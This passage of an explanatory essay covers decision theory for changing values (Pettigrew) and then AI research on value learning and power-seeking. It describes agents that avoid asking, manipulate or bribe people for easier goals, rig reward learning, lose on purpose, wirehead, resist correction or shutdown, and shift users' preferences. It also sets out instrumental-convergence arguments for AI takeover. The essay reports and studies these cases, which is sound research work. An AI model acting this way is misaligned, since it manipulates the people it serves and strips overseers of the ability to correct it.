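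Pettigrew also sees no reason to let such preferences settle the matter. Someone who watches reality television and wishes he preferred Handel could learn to love Handel, or he could stop being a snob and drop the wish. One could argue that the wish deserves more weight because it comes from reflection, which Pettigrew grants can expose a fault in someone's preferences, such as the loop in the candidate's ranking of the dean's three contracts. But if her old and new values are both coherent, she can only judge one set better by the standards of one of them.

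The last approach treats values as opinions about what is objectively worthwhile. A change of values is then a change of opinion, so the reasoning about the farmer and her survey applies. Suppose Effie is 20 and may join the army. She thinks that the true worth of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, and that a civilian's life is worth 5 either way. By the age of 30 she will be 90% sure of one view or the other, so she will value soldiering at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these equally likely, so her expected later valuation is 5. This equals her valuation today, because her present opinion already takes account of what she may come to think.

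If someone expects his opinion to change for a bad reason, he can ignore the change. If he expects to move from one reasonable opinion to another, he can treat his later self like any other sensible person who disagrees with him. Pettigrew grants that this would solve the problem, but thinks it requires far too many facts about value. Most people would agree that destroying the world is objectively worse than scratching a finger, but it is much less plausible that there is a fact about exactly how much better studying physics is than playing in a band. An objectivist could reply that the facts settle only some comparisons. But then several utility functions would fit the facts, and if some favoured the police and others conservation, Aneri would still not know which to choose.

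### Averaging the selves

Like Strotz, Pettigrew compares a person's selves at different times to different people. He treats the person as a group in which the present self makes decisions for the whole group.

He thinks that Aneri can still use her present beliefs, as long as she has taken into account what her other selves' beliefs tell her. Suppose someone has to decide for a group whose members share values but disagree about the facts. If the decider listens to them all and then acts on her own best judgement, nobody has been treated unfairly, because they were all trying to get at the truth. If instead they have different values and she acts only on her own, the others can fairly complain that she ignored theirs, because a subjectivist about values doesn't think they are all trying to find the same right answer.

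Pettigrew therefore averages the selves' utilities. For each way *s* that her life might go,

U(*s*) = α₁U₁(*s*) + α₂U₂(*s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*s*)

Here U₁, U₂ and so on are the utility functions of the past, present and future selves who exist in *s*. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on set how much each self counts and add up to 1. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value of U, calculated with her present credences.

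Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w* and her later self a weight of 1 − *w*. Joining the police is then worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 7*w*. Conservation is worth 5 whatever the weights, because her present self and her later self in that career both value it at 5. She should therefore join the police if *w* is less than 5/7 (about 0.71) and choose conservation if *w* is greater. For example, joining the police is worth 6.5 with equal weights, but only 4.4 with a weight of 0.8 on her present self.

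The later officer's low opinion of conservation work, the 1 in the table, doesn't affect this. If Aneri chooses conservation, that officer never exists and so can't be dissatisfied.

The result also depends heavily on how happy the officer would be. In Pettigrew's story, police work would suit her later values only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones, which fits a utility of 5.5 better than one of 10. With 5.5, she should join the police only if her present self's weight is below 0.2.

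Pettigrew's argument for averaging is that a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's values than it needs to be. Suppose one friend values the cinema at 3 and darts at 6, a second values them at 8 and 9, and a third at 6 and 3. Setting the group's utilities at 6 and 1 would be a bad compromise, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' values. If we plot the friends' utilities as the corners of a triangle, the weighted averages are exactly the points in the triangle. For any point outside it, some point in it is closer to all three corners, but for a point in the triangle, no other point is closer to all three. The argument depends on measuring the distance between people's values in a straight line, which Pettigrew derives from further conditions. It also doesn't favour any particular weights, since every choice of weights gives a point in the triangle.

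Averaging two people's utilities can lead to opposite choices depending on whether we average their utilities for the options or for the possible outcomes, which is hard to foresee from the everyday idea of compromise. Suppose Maura and Noni can stay at home, which each values at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75% sure that it is the sort of film she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. The average is 1, so they should go. But if we first average their utilities for each sort of film, both averages are −1, so they should stay at home.

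The same thing can happen among one person's selves. Pettigrew gives the example of adopting a child. If the selves are weighted equally, adopting is worth 2 when he describes the outcome only as becoming the child's parent, and 0 when he also specifies whether the child turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert. Not adopting is worth 1, so whether to adopt depends on how detailed the description is. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe each outcome so fully that none of the person's past, present or possible future selves would care about any further detail.

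### A common scale

The calculation for Aneri assumes that 10 for the later officer is worth twice as much as 5 for Aneri now. But a utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. Values of 5 for police work and 0.5 for conservation represent the officer's preferences just as well as 10 and 1, and so do 20 and 11. With 5 in place of 10, joining the police is worth 5 − 2*w*, which is never more than conservation is worth. With 20, she should join unless *w* is above 15/17, or about 0.88.

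The two selves of Parfit's Russian need to share a unit of utility, but not a zero. Suppose the young man values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man values these at 2 and 8. If the young man's weight is *w*, giving the land away is worth 2 + 8*w* and keeping it is worth 8 − 8*w*, so he should give it away if *w* is more than 3/8. Adding 10 to both of the older man's numbers would change nothing, because it would raise both options by the same amount. Such an addition matters for Aneri because the officer exists only if she joins the police, so adding to the officer's utilities raises only the value of joining. Pettigrew concludes that when a choice affects which selves will exist, they must share a zero as well as a unit.

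One way to do this is to assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to her best. But then a person could increase the utility of a lemon ice cream by thinking of a new and more horrible torture, since everything between the new worst outcome and the best would move up the scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested instead that we imagine ourselves in other people's places. Aneri would ask whether it is better to be her current self, working in conservation, or her later self, working in the police. But Paul argues that people can't accurately imagine being someone changed by a transformative experience.

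Aneri might also look for things she will value equally before and after becoming a police officer, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream. But in this theory, utilities belong primarily to complete outcomes. Eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer includes being a police officer, which she will have come to value more.

Pettigrew himself suggests comparing differences. Suppose the later officer judges that her liking for police work has grown by the gap between two outcomes that her old self rated 7 apart. Police work then goes from 3 to 10. If she judges that her liking for conservation has fallen by a gap of 4, it goes from 5 to 1. These two judgements fix the zero and the unit. Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably make such judgements, but the officer is best placed to make them because she remembers her old values. Aneri has to decide before that officer exists, so she can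 only estimate what the officer would say.

### What settles the weights?

Aneri might give more weight to selves who resemble her present self, or to selves closer in time. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on such choices. He denies that rationality requires equal weights, because equal weights could alienate a person from her own decisions. With equal weights, giving the Russian's land away is worth 6 and keeping it is worth 4, so the older man would have to give up land he wants to keep for the sake of ideals he no longer holds.

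If each self favours himself, however, they will disagree. Suppose each man gives his own values a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. Giving the land away then wins by 7.6 to 2.4 under the young man's weights, while keeping it wins by 5.6 to 4.4 under the older man's. The Russian is then time-inconsistent even though both men take each other's values into account, and the young man still needs his wife's promise.

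In the essay for Open for Debate, Pettigrew says that something like a moral duty limits how people can weight their past and future selves. They must give some weight to future selves, who will live with the results of their decisions, and to past selves who made sacrifices for them. He admits that this doesn't determine how much weight each self should get.

Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing the objection that a person's present utilities already include however much she cares about what she will want later, leaving the model nothing to average. He agrees that this would be right if utilities only summarized her choices, but he thinks they measure how strongly she desires things. On his view, Aneri can have one set of desires now, another later, and a further set of utilities for making decisions that takes both into account.

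A sceptic can still say that "Which self should I listen to?" has merely become "How much should I listen to each?" Aneri's opinion about the weights might change if she joined the police. She would then need to decide which opinion to use, which could lead to a regress. Pettigrew rejected the appeal to higher-order preferences partly for this reason. His best defence is that the weights depend on what she owes her other selves, and not only on what she wants. But he doesn't claim that these duties fully determine the weights.

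Even so, Aneri's question is easier than before, because with Pettigrew's numbers she only needs to know whether her present self should count for more than 5/7, not the exact weight. She can also tell whether a friend who disagrees with her has a different view of the weights or just a different guess about how much Aneri would enjoy police work.

Pettigrew had earlier tried to determine which selves count by the type of value at stake. In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, he imagines a Disney fan who can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a water park, but knows he will have lost interest by then. He shouldn't pay, because only the self who visits the park has a stake in enjoying it. Pettigrew also imagines someone who can choose her country's immigration policy for twenty years from now, and expects her views to have become illiberal by then.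 She should choose a liberal policy, because she regards her future view as a mistake. In choices about friendships and careers, the present self and all the future ones count. Aneri's choice seems to be of this last kind, so the case for joining the police would be stronger the longer she expected to be a contented officer.

By this rule the young Russian should sign, because he thinks his socialism is correct, not a matter of taste. But a hard-hearted young heir who expected to become generous, and who thought generosity was a mistake, would have just as good a reason to bind himself to keep the land.

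## Artificial agents that learn or revise their goals

An employee who hopes to leave early may avoid asking her boss whether there is anything else to do. She suspects there is, and once she hears about it she will feel obliged to stay. In general, someone who knows that the answer to a question may change her aims has a reason, given her present aims, not to ask it.

It is very hard to write down everything an artificial agent should care about, so some researchers have proposed agents that learn their goals from people, roughly as children do. But an agent that is still learning its goals already has some, and these may affect what it is willing to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a formal account of how this can go wrong. A capable agent could avoid asking people questions, ask them when they are tired, phrase the questions in a leading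 way, or bribe someone for the answer it prefers.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. One utility function counts cakes, the other counts deaths, and the agent gives each a 50% chance of being correct. "Correct" just means confirmed by whatever the designers have programmed the agent to treat as settling the matter, such as their own answer to a question. The agent can ask the designers before it either bakes one cake or causes three deaths.

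If the agent doesn't ask, it still gives each utility function half the weight. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it kills three people.

If the agent asks, there is a 50% chance that it will bake one cake and a 50% chance that it will cause three deaths. By its present weights, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. The agent doesn't ask, because causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5. But it is judging its later actions by weights it will no longer have when it acts. It will value the cake at 1 if it hears "cake" and the three deaths at 3 if it hears "death". By those weights, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5.

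Armstrong therefore lets the weights depend on what happens. The value of a possible future *w* is

the sum, over all utility functions *u*, of P(*u* is correct, given *w*) × *u*(*w*)

This gives the agent a reason to ask, but only while it doesn't know the answer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier conversations that the designers will say "cake". Asking will lead to one cake, which is worth 1, but killing three people without asking is still worth 1.5, because the weights stay at 50% until the agent hears the answer. The agent therefore kills them, even though it knows what the designers would have said.

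If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up anything less than 1.5 to hear an answer it already expects.

### A rule borrowed from belief

The farmer's expected later credence had to equal her credence today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. The agent's expected later weight on each utility function must equal its current weight, whatever the agent does.

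For the farmer, the rule follows from Bayesian updating. Nothing guarantees it for the agent, because the designers have made the correct utility function depend partly on whether the agent asks, so they have to impose the rule separately. An agent that obeyed it and expected to hear "cake" would already give cakes a weight of 1, and would bake one without asking. An agent that obeyed it and thought the two answers equally likely could still learn by asking. Its weight on cakes would move from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which average 0.5.

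But Armstrong shows that an agent can obey this rule and still avoid learning. Suppose it can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of the easy thing, which has an expected worth of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it knows the designers will say the hard thing is right, so it will make one of those, which is worth 1. It therefore prefers not to ask. The agent still obeys the rule because cakes are as likely to be hard as easy, so asking wouldn't change its expected weight on cakes.

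The rule also allows the agent to interfere with the people who answer. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to say "cake" or "death". The agent could build a robot that rewires her brain so that she answers at random, or gives the opposite of the answer she was about to give. Each answer would still have a 50% chance, so the expected weights would stay the same.

Armstrong repairs the rule by requiring the equation to hold given any fact, not just on average. In the example of the hard and easy options, if death is easy, asking is certain to reduce the weight on death to 0. The agent's weight on death, given that death is easy, must therefore already be 0, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. The repaired rule also excludes the robots, if "she was going to say cake" counts as a fact. Given that fact, an honest question raises the weight on cakes to 1, while the first robot leaves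 it at 0.5 on average and the second reduces it to 0. Armstrong warned that the rule might be too strong to be useful, and he didn't know how to build an agent that obeys it.

### Paying an agent to change

Another approach is to let the agent switch from one utility function to another and make it indifferent to the switch. Armstrong's earlier post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea with the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. She would lose nothing by switching to Oxfam if someone else gave £9 a day to the malaria charity in her place. In the same way, someone should accept a change in her values if she is compensated for the difference, judged by her present values, between what she would achieve if she kept them and what she would achieve if she didn't.

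Designers can pay an artificial agent directly in utility. In the 2015 version, an agent that switches from *u* to *v* afterwards maximises

*v* − (the *v* it expects if it switches) + (the *u* it expects if it doesn't)

Suppose the agent's utility is the number of cakes it bakes, and it expects to bake 3. If the designers switch its goal to loaves, it expects to bake 8 loaves. After the switch, its utility will be the number of loaves, minus 8, plus 3. It expects this to equal 3, the same as without the switch, so it has no reason to cause the switch or to prevent it. Adding and subtracting constants doesn't affect its choices, so after the switch it will bake as many loaves as it can.

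This indifference makes the agent plan as if its goal will never change. Suppose it can bake two cakes today or three next week, and knows that the designers will switch its goal from cakes to loaves in between. It will wait for the three cakes, but next week it won't bake any, because cakes will no longer be its goal. Before the switch, it would also give up any number of future loaves for a slightly better cake. Armstrong regards this as an unavoidable, though perhaps undesirable, part of the design. The agent may also have no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and it could build other agents without that mechanism.

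### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider agents that learn a reward function, the numerical score they are built to maximise, while acting on what they have learned so far. In their example, a child choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent names. Whether this counts as learning depends on what she already believes about her parents.

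| What the child believes | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Riggable |

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Learning is *unriggable* if the agent's expected reward function, the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever policy it follows. The second case meets this condition because the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, but the third does not, because she can make the average all banker or all doctor by choosing whom to ask.

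Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is to be right, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. In the first case, asking either parent reveals what both of them think. In the second case, no such facts exist. If the child's mother says "banker", the child becomes certain that she should be a banker, so that must be right even in a world where her father would have said "doctor". But if she asked her father in that world, she would become certain that she should be a doctor, so the same facts would have to make both careers right.

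All uninfluenceable learning is unriggable. If the right reward function depends only on the environment, the expected reward function is an average over possible environments, and the agent's policy doesn't affect it. But unriggable learning can still be influenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black, and normally the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whatever it chooses, the reward is equally likely to be for white winning or for black winning, so the learning is unriggable. The agent will still choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

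They also prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour. This depends on some very odd reward functions. In the second case of the child, if both parents would say "banker", the uninfluenceable process makes the right reward function 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is half of each. After her mother says "banker", the child thinks these two situations equally likely, so the expected reward function is their average, which is the banker's. By the same theorem, some uninfluenceable process makes it best for the chess agent to lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process is therefore safe only if its reward functions are ones the designers would have chosen.

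### Losing by every standard

Riggable learning can lead an agent to do something worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the child in the third case can score 10 as a banker or 1 as a doctor, and asking her mother lowers her score by 1 under either reward function.

| | Ask mother | Ask father |
|---|---|---|
| By the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| By the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |

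Asking her father is better in both rows. But if she asks her mother, she will adopt the first row and score 9, and if she asks her father, she will adopt the second and score 1. She therefore asks her mother, and gives up 1 point to acquire a goal that is easier to satisfy.

An agent that makes the best choices under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Under a riggable process, it may, depending on the reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions would make the agent accept one.

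They also trained simulated agents on a small grid. One square held money, worth 10 to a banker, and another held a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and an agent could ask a parent by walking to that parent's square. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask and went straight to the money. It valued the money at 5, half its worth to a banker, because it was still undecided between the two careers. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. This is the cake-or-death problem again, in an agent that learned the behaviour by trial and error.

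For comparison, they trained a second agent whose reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked. It didn't need to visit her when it already knew her answer, so it went to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

The second agent illustrates a general remedy, which they explain with the example of an envelope. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write one itself, so its learning is riggable. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward function that someone *would have* put there if we had never switched the agent on, writing its own achieves nothing, because what it writes is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained without it.

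The remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can adjust while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers also have to define what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", two problems the paper leaves unsolved.

### Rewriting one's own utility function

An agent that can edit its own program can change its utility function directly, without influencing anyone's answers. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent wouldn't want to do this, because its present goal is more likely to be achieved if its later self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that whether an agent would want to make this change depends on how it evaluates the future.

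In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves, and its utility after each move is a reward between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose its reward averages 0.5 per move when it tries to win and would average 0.1 if it stopped trying. Suppose also that it gives each move 0.9 times the weight of the move before, so a steady utility of 1 adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

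| Type of agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it uses the bug. Afterwards it may care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to switch off. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, so it is indifferent to the bug and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts that it would play badly after the change, so it leaves its utility function alone.

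Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. Adopting a worse policy would be a bad action by that utility function, so the agent never does it. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each action would modify it. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since that changes the agent's information and not its utility function.

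A realistic agent serves its designers well only if its original utility function was right. If they made a mistake, the agent will resist correction. If it learns its values through changes to its utility function, it will prefer to become an agent that no longer learns. This is the first version of the cake-or-death problem, in which the agent judges its later actions by its present weights. An agent that judges them by its later values instead is like the hedonistic agent, or the child who gives something up to get an easier goal.

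Uninfluenceable learning avoids the dilemma because the agent's underlying goal never changes. It always aims to satisfy whichever reward function is correct, and learning changes only its beliefs about which one that is. In the previous section, Effie thought of her values the same way when she was considering joining the army. For an artificial agent, though, designers can stipulate what makes a reward function correct, so they don't need to assume that there are objective facts about value.

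### When the system changes the people

All this assumes that the preferences an agent learns are stable. But people's preferences change, and an artificial assistant may change them further. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind. The assistant's actions can affect the person's state of mind as well as the rest of the world.

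In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist for the next round, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Each version of Bob also has a view about what the system should do when he is in the other state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
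| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each round by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Over two rounds, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 = 20, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three rounds, doing nothing scores 30, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans three rounds ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would hate the idea now.

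Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems in which a person's reward function can change once and never change back. If a higher average reward is possible after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Any reward the system loses while influencing the person is temporary, but the gain continues for as long as the system is in use.

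Having a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets more attention immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system will choose it if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it plans further. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

They then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Several of these fail in the case of Derek, an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet.

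| Objective | Which preferences count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | The same happens, even with only one round |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one; Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
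| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system often can't do anything useful |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | The system chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set is correct, and Derek may still become an unhappy poet |
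| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | The system often can't do anything at all |

Under initial reward, the system considers only Derek's present preferences. Those preferences are for a life that would change them, so the system makes him a poet and keeps him one, however much he comes to dislike it. This result is perhaps the least expected, since such a system would seem to have no reason to change his preferences.

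Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD, which lets a system influence someone only if the result is at least as good, by every set of preferences she could come to have, as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one for which any other passing policy that is better by some of those preferences is worse by others. But Bob's two sets of preferences disagree so sharply that the system can only leave him alone. The test also requires a definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for real systems.

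Some existing methods resemble the riskier objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to optimizing real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is close to optimizing final reward, and the model can score well by flattering the raters. These comparisons greatly simplify the methods, but they help identify the kinds of influence that training might encourage. They don't measure how much influence such systems actually have.

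Once a designer has chosen one of these objectives, we can always rewrite the problem with a single, fixed reward function, but this doesn't help the designer choose. Carroll and colleagues argue that in some cases the mathematics can't settle the choice even in principle. Suppose Diana has an artificial personal trainer. While she is tired, she doesn't want it to nudge her into exercising. If it does, she will have more energy, be glad of the nudges, and want them even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories". Many people would say that the system should nudge Diana but not show Bob conspiracy theories, but any objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

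One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Diana may have chosen to have a trainer, for example, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could list everything relevant and express it in rewards. Designers of a social media feed would face countless such cases, because almost anything the feed shows could influence someone's hobbies, travel plans or politics.

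## Power as a means to almost any end

Parents who don't know what their daughter will want from life can still advise her to save money, look after her health and stay out of prison, because money, health and freedom help with nearly any aim.

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this observation to artificial agents, arguing that an intelligent agent would want to keep its present goal. Such an agent is also more likely to get what it wants, whatever that is, if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. Omohundro therefore expected capable agents with very different goals to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and researchers now call it instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power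 by default?* that most of the aims on lists like Omohundro's are forms of power or ways to get it.

The remark has exceptions, such as a monk who wants to own nothing, so it can hold only for most goals. But there are infinitely many possible goals, so it isn't obvious what "most" means.

### An average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the remark an exact form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines, perhaps with some element of chance, where it goes next. Its reward depends only on the state it is in, and each step counts for a fraction γ of the step before. For a reward function R, let V\*(*s*) be the most that the agent can expect to collect if it starts in state *s* and follows the best possible policy. A state gives the agent power if V\*(*s*) is high on average over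 many reward functions:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The factor in front only sets the scale. If the agent spends the rest of time in a state with reward *r*, it collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = *r* × γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor turns this back into *r*.

For example, suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a room where the robot can only shut down for good. The right door leads to a room from which it can go to the kitchen, the garden or the garage, and it will stay wherever it goes. Suppose also that it cares only about where it ends up. We know nothing else about its goal, so we draw the reward for each of the four end states independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

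The room on the left has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. In the room on the right, the robot can pick the highest of three numbers. Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four gaps of the same average length, so the highest point is at 3/4 on average, which is that room's power. The right door is also the better choice with probability 3/4, because each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward and three of them are on the right.

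The two figures of 3/4 measure different things. If the left side had a second end state, the left room's power would be 2/3, and the right door would be better with probability 3/5.

Kreps used much the same formula to value a menu for someone unsure of her own future tastes. Here an onlooker is unsure of the robot's goal, though the robot may have a definite one.

### Swapping the rewards

Drawing the rewards evenly and independently is a strong assumption, and the main argument doesn't need it. Take any reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other end states:

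| | Shutdown | Kitchen | Garden | Garage | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Left |
| Swap shutdown and kitchen | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | Right |
| Swap shutdown and garden | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Right |
| Swap shutdown and garage | 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | Right |

Each of these swaps turns every reward function that favours the left door into one that favours the right door. A swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. So among all the ways to arrange a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the right door as the left. Here, 6 of the 24 arrangements favour the left door and 18 favour the right.

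In the theorem, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. The theorem applies when the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that we can relabel the states so that the agent could do everything in the larger branch that it could do in the smaller. The two branches must also lead to separate parts of the environment. If an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, it is enough to compare the states or cycles of states in which it could end up.

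Shutdown usually satisfies the condition, because it is a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on leads to many others. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most reward functions are unrelated to the game's own score.

The result is more than a tautology, even though "power" here just means the ability to collect reward. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is usually the wrong one. One of two states has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, yet moving to the first is optimal only a third of the time. We get the same numbers if a very patient robot can go either straight to a landing, which leads to two end states, or first to a lounge, where it can stay for good or move on to the landing. The lounge gives it three places to end up, so it has more power there. But going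 to the lounge is best only if the lounge itself has the highest reward of the three, because otherwise the robot wastes a step on the way to somewhere better. This gap between having power and choosing well would be hard to notice from the original remark.

The definition can also overstate an agent's power. For any person, some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but she doesn't have the power to win the lottery, because she has no way to find that policy. Turner and colleagues suggest instead measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about.

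"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its theorems only for agents that act optimally and can see the whole state of their environment, and few real agents do either. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also notes that some rearrangements of a reward function may be much more likely than others, since designers try to specify good reward functions.

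### Agents that are not optimal

The swapping argument also works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as a change in their settings can redirect them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a decision-making procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if one fixed rearrangement of its settings would lead it to the second set whenever the original settings lead it to the first. The settings might be a reward function, but they needn't be. A program that tries actions at random for a while and then repeats whichever gave the highest reward is retargetable, but one that does the same thing whatever its settings is not.

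They also prove that the tendency is stronger when there are more ways to redirect a procedure. If three different swaps lead away from shutdown, as in the table, then at least three times as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. The first theorem guaranteed only that at least as many would favour staying on.

One of Turner and Tadepalli's illustrations is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts in a room with a key and can leave the room to find a sword and other items. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores further will stay in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword, and leave if we swap their values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become easier to redirect as they improve, and will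 then produce agents that seek power for most settings.

Suppose that, in the same game, the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. Most ways of arranging the rewards among the places where it could end up favour climbing down, but most ways of arranging them among the moves themselves favour one of the four fatal moves. So the theorem supports the everyday remark only for agents that choose their actions for their later outcomes.

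Turner became more critical of the original theorem's relevance to trained agents. Designers use rewards to adjust an agent during training, but the resulting agent needn't care about reward, just as a child rewarded for practising the piano may grow up to care about music and not about rewards. Turner came to regard the theorems as more informative about whatever goals an agent represents internally than about the best policies for a reward function, though this leaves open which goals those will be.

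### From useful to catastrophic

Researchers have used instrumental convergence to argue that advanced artificial agents might take power from humanity, and this argument needs more than the theorems provide. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The later paper distinguishes three claims:

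- **Goal realization.** Certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may want power without wanting to destroy every rival. One can reply that a robbery would damage the goals of a person with such scruples, and that the worry is about agents without them. But that reply needs a reason to expect agents without scruples, and the swapping argument doesn't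 provide one.

Thorstad adds that power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in this sense too. It might resist being shut down, but this doesn't threaten humanity unless the agent was already pursuing something harmful. Turner and colleagues said they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

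### What should we count?

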